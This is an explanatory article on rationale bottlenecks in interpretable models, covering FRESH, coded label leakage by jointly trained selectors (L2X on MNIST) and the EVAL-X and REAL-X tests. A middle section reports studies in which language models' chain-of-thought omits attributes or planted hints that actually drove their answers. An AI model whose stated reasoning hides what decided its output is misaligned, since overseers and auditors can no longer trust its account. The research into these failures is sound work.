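# Forcing an answer to pass through a rationale: what pipeline bottlenecks guarantee and what they do not

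## What it means to route an answer through a rationale

A rationale pipeline is an AI system that answers in two steps. A producer reads the input and selects or writes something shorter, called the rationale. An answerer then uses the rationale to give the answer, without seeing the rest of the input. This restriction is called a bottleneck. The rationale may be a few highlighted words, a patch of pixels, a paragraph of prose or a computer program. Researchers build such systems because it is hard to work out a large neural network's reasons from its weights, but a designer can at least control what information the network answers from. The early examples, from the mid-2010s, were text classifiers that highlighted words. Developers have since applied the idea to question answering and to language models that reason at length.

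Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use an invented one-sentence film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The task is to label reviews positive or negative. Suppose the producer marks the word "disappointed". The answerer receives that word, with blanks in place of the others, and returns "negative". The producer m_s turns the review x into a mask of ones and zeros, one per word, and the answerer m_p sees only the words under the ones, so the whole system computes m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x). The label is debatable, since the reviewer's complaint is that the film was too short, but "interesting" and "Iran" could not have influenced the answerer because it never received those words.

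### Three arrangements

Many systems display an answer next to explanatory text. They look alike on screen, but they differ in whether the answer or the text is produced first and in which inputs the answering step receives.

In the loosest arrangement, the model predicts the answer before extracting a rationale. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework of this kind. A classifier reads the full text and predicts a label, then an extractor scores each word by how strongly it influenced that label and keeps the top-scoring share. Both parts are trained to make the rationale accurate, and it may well be, but deleting it would not change the answer.

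In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out steps before it answers, so the steps can influence the answer. But the prompt also has a direct path to the answer that bypasses the rationale. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention that lets each new word draw on all the earlier ones. The answer therefore depends on the prompt and the reasoning together, as Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) point out in *Reasoning as Compression*. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) observe in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* that nothing prevents the model from bypassing its written reasoning altogether. Models that emit a label and a rationale as one joint output have the same weakness. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) repeat a warning from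 the developers of one such model that it could make up an explanation that sounds reasonable.

A true bottleneck removes the direct path from the input to the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues do this with two separately trained networks, one that maps inputs to written rationales and one that maps rationales to answers. Viteri and colleagues use a single language model, which writes its reasoning with the question in view and then predicts the answer from a context that contains the reasoning but not the question.

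### The condition in symbols

Write x for the input, r for the rationale and y for the answer the system gives. Any system that yields both a rationale and an answer satisfies

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r),

since this is just the definition of conditional probability. The bottleneck removes one letter from the last factor:

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) p(y | r).

Dividing both lines by p(r | x) gives p(y | x, r) = p(y | r), so y is independent of x given r. Given the rationale, the rest of the input does not affect the probability of any answer. If "interesting" in the film review were changed to "tedious" and the producer still sent "disappointed" from the same position, the answerer's probabilities would not change.

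Variables that line up this way form a Markov chain, x → r → y, and a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to them. Xie, in lecture notes on information theory, glosses it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With capitals for the random quantities, the theorem is

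I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; R) and I(X; Y) ≤ I(R; Y).

The left-hand inequality follows from writing the information that R and Y jointly carry about X in two ways: I(X; R) + I(X; Y | R) = I(X; Y) + I(X; R | Y). The bottleneck makes I(X; Y | R) zero, and I(X; R | Y) cannot be negative, so I(X; R) is at least as large as I(X; Y). By the same reasoning, once training has fixed the weights, the answers cannot carry more information about the correct label than the rationales do. If the producer leaves the decisive fact out of the rationale, even a highly capable answerer cannot recover it from the input.

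The inequality limits how much information passes through the rationale, but not how that information is encoded. A single highlighted word in a thirteen-word review can be in any of thirteen positions, so its position can convey about 3.7 bits, while a choice between positive and negative needs at most one. The position could therefore convey the whole verdict regardless of what the word means, a failure known as label encoding.

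### Leaving the question visible

Hiding the entire input is awkward when the answerer has to know what the question was. Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, work on questions about a supplied passage and hide only the passage. Their answering step gets the question and an extract. With q for the question and d for the passage, the condition becomes

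p(r, y | q, d) = p(r | q, d) p(y | q, r),

and the matching inequality is I(D; Y | Q) ≤ I(D; R | Q). The same conditional form of the theorem appears in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), as a bound on how much private information can leak down a chain of language-model agents.

This is a weaker guarantee. Anything suggestive in the question can still influence the answer directly, and the answerer can also use what it learned in training. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that their model may rely on such knowledge. For example, a model that already knew the story might correctly answer a question about who revived Eshmun in Phoenician myth. The access guarantee is therefore that the answerer received the rationale, any inputs openly left visible, and nothing else about the case.

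### What a reader gains by looking at less

The argument for trusting these systems starts from the guarantee that text outside the rationale cannot have reached the answerer. A person checking the answerer's step therefore has less to read and fewer possible causes to consider. Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses for highlights: dispute, debug and advice.

Someone can use a rationale to dispute a decision, for instance in a legal setting. They can object that the system wrongly ignored certain words, or that the words it selected should have led to a different result. The film reviewer might object that "interesting" was missing from the highlight. The same objection would not work against an unrestricted classifier, because that classifier received "interesting" as input and may have given it some weight.

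Developers use the same division when debugging. Either the producer selected the wrong part of the input, or the answerer drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and the two faults need different fixes.

Users who seek advice do not know the correct answer, but they can compare the rationale with their own sense of what should matter and lower their trust if, for example, the highlights fall on commas and function words.

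Some evidence suggests that rationales help people check answers. Eisenstein and colleagues asked raters to judge a system's answers to 470 reading questions, half of which the system had answered wrongly. With only the passage, raters took a median of 322 seconds per batch of up to five questions. Highlighted extracts with clarifying notes were associated with a saving of about 36 seconds per batch and with more accurate judgments. The gain is modest, and the raters could always see the full passage, so the experiment mostly measures how much rationales help people find the evidence.

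All three uses lean on sufficiency, the property that the rationale alone is enough to reach the answer. For a classifier that has read everything, Chan and colleagues score it as the drop in the probability of the predicted label when only the rationale remains:

suff = p_y(x) − p_y(r).

If a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the whole review and 0.85 on "disappointed" alone, the sufficiency score is 0.05, and lower is better. A pipeline is designed on the assumption that the rationale is sufficient. The answerer will return an answer whatever it receives, but whether the answer is correct depends on whether the rationale contained enough information. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept the assumption for tasks in which a subset of the input words determines the label, but doubt it for commonsense reasoning.

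### Reasoning text with no bottleneck

Chain-of-thought text lacks this restriction and may not offer the same benefits, although it appears to. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasoning of seven language models cited the attributes that affected their decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposed attributes that might affect a decision and wrote pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute. The model under test then decided both applications and gave its reasoning, and another model checked whether that reasoning cited the attribute as a ground for the decision. The study flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

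Acting as a loan officer on 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, Claude treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when explaining the rejection, but as outweighed by creditworthiness when explaining the approval.

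The effect is small, and about a third of the biases flagged across the study have confidence intervals that include zero. In most of the results entries without a flagged bias, the model openly cited the attribute, so omission was not the rule. Still, a bank that relied on the written reasoning to audit its loans would have missed this bias.

Other studies plant a hint at the answer in a multiple-choice prompt and count how often the model acknowledges using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report acknowledgment rates from earlier work of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but repeat a caution that hint tests can overstate the problem. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran twelve open-weight models 41,832 times and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% among the cases where the hint changed the answer. The rate also depends on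 which text is checked. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases and found that in 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary thinking but not in the answer it displayed.

Because planted hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead tested fifteen models on 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from hemispheres and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that the comparison means little across continents, and often answered no again. Such contradictions affected about 13% of pairs for the worst model and two pairs in total for the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The rates vary so widely that one model's rate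 is a poor guide to another's, and all of these models date from early 2026 or before. Even so, Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers base central claims on treating the text as an account of what the model computed.

### Two claims inside the word "faithful"

A bottleneck would have fixed only part of the loan case. If the answerer can't see the application, the sentence about religion can't affect it directly. But the producer has read that sentence, and may therefore call the same debt ratio insurmountable for one applicant and tolerable for another. An answerer that sees only those words will probably reject the first applicant and approve the second, in which case religion has decided the outcome even though the bottleneck is intact.

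Whether the resulting rationale counts as faithful depends on the definition. Chan and colleagues call a rationale faithful when it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible when people find it convincing. Researchers measure plausibility by asking people or by comparing the rationale with highlights that people made. A plausible rationale need not be faithful, as the remarks about debt ratios show. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who study highlights accept a narrower definition, under which a highlight is faithful if the highlighted text was provably the only input to the answerer. Barez and colleagues use a much more demanding definition, which requires an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to produce the decision.

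So the word conflates the claim that the answer came from this rationale with the claim that the rationale shows why the system decided as it did. Only the first follows from the architecture, because the system includes the producer, and the bottleneck condition constrains p(y | r) but not p(r | x). A producer might mark "disappointed" because the word sums up the review, or because people tend to highlight words like it. It might also be a dominant selector, which settles on "negative" for hidden reasons and then picks a word that will lead the answerer to that label. The rationale, the answer and the access guarantee are the same in all three cases. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such a design cannot guarantee any of the meanings readers would naturally attach to a highlight, particularly when the producer and answerer have both trained on the final task.

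## Highlighted text as the only input: the FRESH classifier

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the select-then-classify design. It used about 1.5 million beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The system had to predict a rating and mark the words that supported it. If a reviewer gave a beer five stars for appearance, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The system had to learn which words to select from training data that contained reviews and ratings but no marked phrases.

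Lei and colleagues call the producer a generator and the answerer an encoder. The generator gives each word a probability of selection and samples the mask z from those probabilities, and the encoder predicts the rating y from the selected words. For a single mask, the cost is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where the mask switches on or off, so a phrase is penalized less than the same number of scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they compared highlights. At that setting, selecting "only disappointed" in the film review from the previous section would add a penalty of 6λ₁, with 2λ₁ for the two words and 4λ₁ for the two switches. Selecting "history" and "disappointed" would add 10λ₁, because the mask switches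 four times.

The mask is random, so training minimises the expected cost over the parameters of both networks:

min Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{z∼gen(x)} [cost(z, x, y)].

### Why the joint training was unstable

Computing that expectation exactly would mean trying every mask. A thirteen-word review has 8,192 of them, and a beer review of average length, 145 words, has more than 10⁴³. Nor can ordinary gradient descent adjust the mask directly, because a word is either in or out and there is nothing in between to nudge. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks and used an identity from reinforcement learning, where the method goes by the name REINFORCE:

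∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ],

where θ stands for the generator's parameters. Training makes expensive masks less likely relative to cheap ones. The estimate is noisy, because each mask receives one cost for all its words together. If a mask includes the decisive word and ten useless ones, all eleven share the credit.

The two networks also depend on each other, which Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call a chicken-and-egg problem. The generator learns what matters from the encoder's errors, while the encoder learns only from the words the generator selects. If the generator produces a run of poor masks early in training, the encoder can learn to rely on poor evidence, and its predictions then reward the generator for selecting more of it.

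When training succeeded, 96% of the words that the generator selected for appearance came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, against 81% for a baseline that picked words by attention weight. But success was hard to repeat. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system on BERT, a 2018 language model often adapted into a classifier. On a sentiment task, five runs that differed only in their random seed scored from .49 to .83. The generator also tended to select the whole text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues had to impose a fixed length on its selections at test time.

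### FRESH, step by step

Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), does away with joint training. It works as follows.

1. Train a support model, which is a BERT classifier, to predict the label from the full text. This model will not give the final answer.
2. Use the support model to score every word. One option is the attention weight that each word receives when the model builds its summary of the text. Another is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in the word's representation.
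3. Keep either the k highest-scoring words, wherever they are, or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score. Jain and colleagues set k to the average length of human rationales where a dataset had them, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text, and to 20% elsewhere.
4. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone, with the original labels. At test time each document goes through the same scoring and cutting before this classifier receives anything.

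The support model and the cutting rule together are the producer, and the new classifier is the answerer. A developer can also train a separate extractor to imitate the cuts. This did not improve results by itself, but it let Jain and colleagues mix in human highlights, which helped slightly on one of the two datasets they tried.

The scores in step 2 need not be faithful. Attention weights may not reliably show which words a network used. In BERT's later layers, the representation of "disappointed" may already carry information from any other word in the review, so a high weight on it could partly reflect "short" or "Iran". FRESH uses the scores only to choose the snippet. Misleading scores can make the snippet less useful and lower the accuracy, but the new classifier still receives only the snippet's words and builds its own representations from them.

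Later experiments support this. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, used a scoring method called DeepLift to select text from news articles. The selections scored worse than random ones on the usual sufficiency measure. Yet a FRESH classifier trained on them was nearly as accurate as one trained on the full text, and more accurate than one trained on selections with better sufficiency scores. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise found that good sufficiency scores did not predict whether rationales would improve classification. To find out whether snippets are good enough to classify from, a developer has to train a classifier on them and test it.

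### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Jain and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which averages a score for each class that combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the best of four FRESH variants on each dataset and the better of two versions of the jointly trained design.

| Dataset and task | Text kept | Full text | Best FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
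| SST: sentiment of single sentences | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 |
| AGNews: topic of news items | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Evidence Inference: findings of clinical trials | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Movies: sentiment of film reviews | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| MultiRC: is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 |

Picking the best variant by its test score slightly inflates the results for both designs. The losses range from one to nine points, partly because the texts differ in length. SST sentences average 17 words, so the classifier received only three or four. Film reviews average 728 words, so the 30% it received came to more than 200.

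On MultiRC and Evidence Inference the classifier also received the question, so these scores come with the weaker guarantee that applies when part of the input stays visible. Another possible explanation for the near-tie on MultiRC is that the full-text model made little use of the text outside the rationale. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a classifier that answers from a single sentence. It scored .652 on MultiRC, against .673 for BERT with the whole passage, although the annotated evidence for every question spans at least two sentences. They concluded that a high score on this dataset does not show that a model combined facts.

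More recent systems show the same unevenness. Dai and Goebel train the two networks jointly, using a smoother approximation instead of REINFORCE. Keeping about 10% of the words in film reviews lowered their largest text model's accuracy only from 91.4% to 91.2%, but keeping 15% of the image patches in photographs from twenty categories lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 83.0%. Smaller networks lost more accuracy, with the smallest image model falling from 90.3% to 64.5%. Training it to imitate a larger model's selections and answers raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

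Developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by giving up the bottleneck. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for flagging suspected overdoses. One model extracts relevant sentences from an investigator's report and another classifies the death. With Llama-3.1 as the classifier, macro F1 was .778 from the extracted sentences, .811 from the full report and .829 from both. Supplying both gave the best score, but it lets the classifier base its answer on parts of the report that were not extracted.

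### Asking people to answer from the snippet

Jain and colleagues also had people do the classifier's task. They took 100 documents from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, showed each snippet to three crowdworkers and used the majority answer. On the film reviews, the majority answer was correct 92% of the time with FRESH spans and 99% with human-marked rationales.

People who saw a randomly chosen span of the same length were right 84% of the time, so the 92% is only limited evidence that FRESH finds the important passage. More than 200 consecutive words of a film review usually reveal the verdict, wherever in the review they come from. FRESH's spans led to eight more correct answers per hundred than random ones, and with only 100 reviews, some of that gap may be luck. The gap was smaller on MultiRC, where people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's spans and 65% with random ones, compared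 with 87% with human rationales.

Selection mattered more when the snippet consisted of separate words. On film reviews, people scored 87% from the words that FRESH picked and 65% from random ones, so the scores do find informative words. The comparison of classifiers has no such control, so it is hard to tell how much of the .94 on Movies comes from good selection and how much from keeping 30% of a long review.

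### The guarantee and its limit

For FRESH, the access guarantee means that two documents get the same answer if they yield the same snippet and any question asked about them is the same, whatever else they contain. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion". It covers only the classifier's step. Changing "interesting" to "tedious" in the film review could shift the support model's scores and lead FRESH to cut a different snippet, which could change the answer even though neither word was ever in the rationale.

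Jain and colleagues concede that their approach cannot readily show "why this specific rationale was selected in the first place", and that they do not clearly understand how the classifier uses the snippet.

The first gap is more serious because the support model has learned to predict the label from the full text. It makes that prediction before FRESH cuts anything, and the scores come from the same computation. Suppose the support model has learned that reviews of films about Iran tend to be negative. It might predict "negative" largely because of "Iran" and still put its highest attention weight on "disappointed". The final classifier would then predict "negative" without receiving "Iran". In that case the support model would be a dominant selector, a possibility researchers can probe by training a classifier on the mask alone.

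This can happen most easily when a document contains evidence for more than one answer. Glockner and colleagues reproduce part of a negative film review in which four consecutive sentences praise the acting and story before a fifth says that the film "ultimately fails". The verdict a snippet supports depends on whether it comes from the first four sentences or the fifth, so whatever chooses the snippet has largely chosen the answer. Their single-sentence classifier scored only .533 on Movies, compared with .901 for BERT, but did better when they also trained it on human highlights. They advise showing the selected evidence in context so that readers can notice what it leaves out.

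Because the models are trained separately, the support model gets no feedback from the final classifier, so the two cannot develop a private code, as jointly trained networks can. But the final classifier still learns from any regularity that selecting the text introduces, and Liu and colleagues show that selection can tie a pattern to a label even when the two were unrelated in the original data.

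In the overdose system, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues trained the extractor to find sentences that bear on a list of features drawn up by experts, such as a history of opioid use or injection equipment at the scene. They did not train it on the verdict, and each sentence it selects corresponds to an item on the list, so a reader has at least a stated reason for the choice. The extractor still makes mistakes, partly because its training labels came from three language models whose labels agreed only moderately. In one overdose case, it selected the family's denial of drug use and a statement that no illicit drugs were found, and the classifier wrongly ruled out an overdose. An expert who checked those sentences against the report could have corrected the selection before the classifier ran.

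### New domains and later dates

The guarantee holds for any document, but the accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained FRESH on one set of reviews and tested it on others without retraining. In five of twelve pairings, its score did not differ significantly from that of a full-text model trained and tested on the same data. All five results depended on scoring the text with either DeepLift or scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients. With plain attention, a classifier trained on SST sentences scored 52.6 out of 100 on longer film reviews, compared with 81.8 for scaled attention and 84.3 for the full-text model. Scaled attention also sometimes did badly. After training on Yelp reviews, it scored 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 for the full-text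 model.

HardKuma, a jointly trained system, matched its full-text counterpart in nine of the twelve pairings, but that counterpart was an older and weaker network. FRESH with scaled attention scored higher than HardKuma in eleven of the twelve.

A change in time period seems to matter less than a change in subject. When Zhao and colleagues trained on older text and tested on newer text, the performance of FRESH with scaled attention mostly rose and fell with that of full-text BERT, except on a fact-checking dataset with many classes and few examples.

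A bottleneck can also help when someone adds distracting text to the input, since a good producer will leave that text out. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, a 2022 study of such attacks, found that select-then-classify models in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, while full-text models lost 11% to 27%. The benefit varied with the wording and position of the added text. Training the producer on human highlights made the losses 4 to 10 points larger in these tests.

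## A selector that passes the answer in code: classifying digits from one pixel

Joint training, unlike the separate training in FRESH, can reward a producer and an answerer for developing a private code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested a jointly trained method called L2X on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The producer received the whole image and passed on one pixel in its original position, with the other 783 blanked. The answerer identified the digit correctly from that pixel 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel.

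The pixel's position must encode the digit, because the shade of one pixel cannot separate ten digits that reliably. The producer classifies the digit from the full image and then picks a position that stands for it, perhaps one spot near the top edge for a 3 and another for an 8. The answerer has learned the same table during training and only has to look up the position. The access guarantee still holds, but the producer has done the classification, and a reader cannot learn from the highlighted pixel why the image counts as a 3.

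### Why one pixel is enough

A choice among 784 positions can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With about 78 positions per digit, the producer could vary its choice from image to image, and even use only pixels on the pen stroke, without making the code ambiguous to the answerer. A person looking at a few examples might not notice a pattern.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective favors this outcome. Write s for the mask, x_s for the image with only the selected pixels visible, p_β for the producer and q_θ for the answerer. Joint training looks for

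max over β and θ of E[log q_θ(y | x_s) − λ|s|], with s drawn from p_β(s | x).

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label, and the second penalizes each selected pixel by λ. INVASE, another jointly trained method, has this kind of penalty, while L2X has a fixed quota of features. Jethani and colleagues tried quotas from 1 to 200 and chose 1, the smallest that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's.

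Their first lemma states that when the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the optimum of the joint objective selects at most one feature. The proof uses the fact that there are enough features to give each class its own. If the producer determines the class and reveals the matching feature, the answerer can give the correct label with probability 1, which maximizes the first term. Selecting a second feature would only increase the penalty.

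The lemma's bound is "at most" one because an empty selection can also serve as a code word. BASE-X, a jointly trained system that Jethani and colleagues included for comparison, marked some 1s and 7s with a few pixels or none.

This also works when the label is uncertain. A related lemma covers systems that output a probability for each class, and it requires only as many masks as there are different sets of probabilities to convey. There are 307,721 masks with up to two pixels, enough to encode the producer's confidence as well as its predicted class. However, these results describe the best possible solution, which real training may not reach.

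### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Tests that train a fresh model on the selected pixels and measure its accuracy, such as the established ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), fail here because the training data contains the code. Jethani, in *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, gives the example of a producer that reveals a pixel on the left of every dog picture and on the right of every cat picture. A new model trained on those selections learns that left means dog, and its high accuracy appears to confirm that the pixels were informative. *Don't be fooled* (2023) gives the same warning about retrained evaluators in general.

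EVAL-X avoids this by training the evaluator on random selections. It solves

max over η of E[log q_η(y | x_r)],

where r is a random mask that includes each pixel with probability one half, whatever the image shows. A given position is visible equally often in 3s and in 8s, so position alone has no bearing on the label. The evaluator can improve only by learning what the visible values imply. A researcher then gives it the selections of the system under test. If the system's own answerer does well on them and EVAL-X does badly, the selections probably contain a code.

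REAL-X puts the same idea into training. Its answerer learns from random masks, exactly as EVAL-X does. The producer then learns to select pixels for that answerer:

max over β of E[log q_θ(y | x_s) − λ|s|], with s drawn from p_β(s | x).

The formula is the same as the joint objective, except that training now adjusts only β. The answerer never trains on the producer's selections, so the producer would gain nothing by using pixel positions as a code for the digits.

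The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the digits and on a set of chest X-rays, first from each system's own answerer and then from EVAL-X.

| System | Digits, own answerer | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own answerer | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
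| All pixels visible | 97.8 | – | 78.0 | – |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) scores this kind of gap as the "degree of unfaithfulness", which is the accuracy of the system's own answerer minus that of a separately trained model on the rationales. With EVAL-X as the separate model, L2X scores 84.6 points on the digits and REAL-X scores 7.1.

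However, a large gap doesn't prove that the selector used a code, because EVAL-X had almost no training on sparse selections. Each pixel was visible half the time, so its training images showed around 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 350. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, because no evaluator could classify digits well from the shade of one pixel. The case of INVASE is less clear. Jethani and colleagues observed that it seemed to train poorly on images and picked much the same pixels whatever the digit. A selection that barely varies can't carry much of a code, so some of INVASE's drop probably comes from EVAL-X's lack of training on sparse selections.

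The X-ray task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in 5,600 images, about half of which showed the condition. Doctors diagnose it by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, so a useful selection should trace the edges of both. Given the selections of the three jointly trained systems, EVAL-X classified the 300 test images little better than chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four systems' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists were judging whether the evidence looked adequate, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, but REAL-X's selections also scored best with EVAL-X.

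### When the deciding feature goes missing

The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues concerns selections that, unlike a single stray pixel, look sensible but leave out the feature on which everything else depended.

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Suppose that, for patients with chest pain, the diagnosis depends on a heart scan if troponin is high and on a lung scan if it is normal. A complete rationale would contain the troponin result and the relevant scan. A jointly trained producer can read the troponin result and pass on only the scan. The answerer learns that a visible heart scan means high troponin and a visible lung scan means normal troponin. Leaving troponin out therefore loses no accuracy and avoids one penalty. Features that determine which of several distinct sets of other features matters are called control-flow features. The lemma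 states that, in any task with such features, the preferred optimum of the joint objective omits them.

A doctor reading such a rationale would see a relevant scan and a reasonable diagnosis, with no sign that a blood test had determined which scan to use.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven random numbers per case, in which the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the label. Across three versions of the task, REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. However, up to 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

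EVAL-X barely detected the omission. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 4.5 points when EVAL-X predicted from INVASE's selections, and hardly changed when it predicted from L2X's. A test that catches a one-pixel code on digits could easily miss an omitted blood test, because the remaining features are informative on their own.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend the lemma to what they call switch features, which matter only through the range they fall in, such as troponin being above or below a threshold. The other relevant features can be the same in each range, and the output can be a number instead of a class. The producer can reveal troponin when it is normal and blank it when it is high, so that a blank means "high". This shortens the average rationale without changing accuracy.

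If the producer hides the feature whenever its value falls in the most common range, it hides the feature as often as that range occurs. For the sign of a symmetric random number, that is half the time. Ellinson and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three artificial tasks with such a switch. INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to the expected half. Omitting the switch accounted for nearly all of INVASE's misses. When the researchers added it to INVASE's selections by hand, the share of relevant features found rose from between 83% and 90% to more than 99%.

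### Replacing blanks with noise

REAL-X gives up joint training, and its answerer has to cope with every possible subset of the input, a number that doubles with each added feature. Hide&Seek keeps joint training and changes what the answerer receives in place of a hidden feature. A blank is easy to recognize. Hide&Seek substitutes a random value drawn from that feature's usual range, so the answerer cannot simply look for the gaps. The producer assigns each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the answerer receives

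z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x̂ is the random value. Because the weights vary smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can train both networks at once. On the artificial data this took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Hide&Seek also identified the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases, and did so more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated.

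Hide&Seek counts a feature as important if its weight exceeds 0.5, but a feature with a weight of 0.4 still partly reaches the answerer. If x and x̂ have equal variance, the true value of such a feature contributes about 31% of the variance in z. The list of important features can therefore omit information the answerer received, whereas a list of selected pixels would be complete.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible in an idealized version, with weights of exactly 0 or 1 and replacements that fit the visible features. Their argument treats the choice of features as fixed, but in practice it depends on the input. For example, a producer might pass on a yes-or-no feature only when it is "yes", and otherwise replace it with a coin toss. An answerer that receives "no" can then infer that the feature was hidden, and therefore that its true value was "no". Ellinson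 and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation of a related replacement scheme they also tried.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof, but they also have gaps. The digit test used only 3s and 8s, so it doesn't repeat the ten-digit test that L2X failed. On real credit-card customer data, with artificial labels that used age as a switch, 28% to 39% of the features that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

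### Codes that EVAL-X accepts

A producer can also pass the answer through words that an honest evaluator would accept as evidence. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately built such a producer for film reviews. A classifier first labeled the full review. The producer then picked the words in the review that were most disproportionately associated with that label in the training data. The only information it used from the classifier was the label.

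The original classifier was right 92.5% of the time. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time when given ten of these words and 92.4% when given a hundred. Hsia and colleagues had treated a drop of ten points as the sign of a code, so EVAL-X did not flag the selections. They also showed that a producer with access to EVAL-X needs only one word, since it can search the review for any word that makes EVAL-X give the desired label.

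Whether this is a failure of EVAL-X depends on its purpose. EVAL-X correctly indicates that a reader could predict the label from the chosen words, but it cannot detect that the producer had settled on the label before choosing them. It is therefore inadequate as a benchmark to optimize against, and no agreed replacement exists. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that current measures for selected rationales and those for feature scores can favor opposite explanations of the same output.

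### Selection with no leakage at all

More recent work has tried to define the fault itself. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, say that a producer leaks the label if knowing which features it chose changes the odds of the label beyond what their values imply. No label leakage means

p(y | x_s) = p(y | x_s, the producer chose s).

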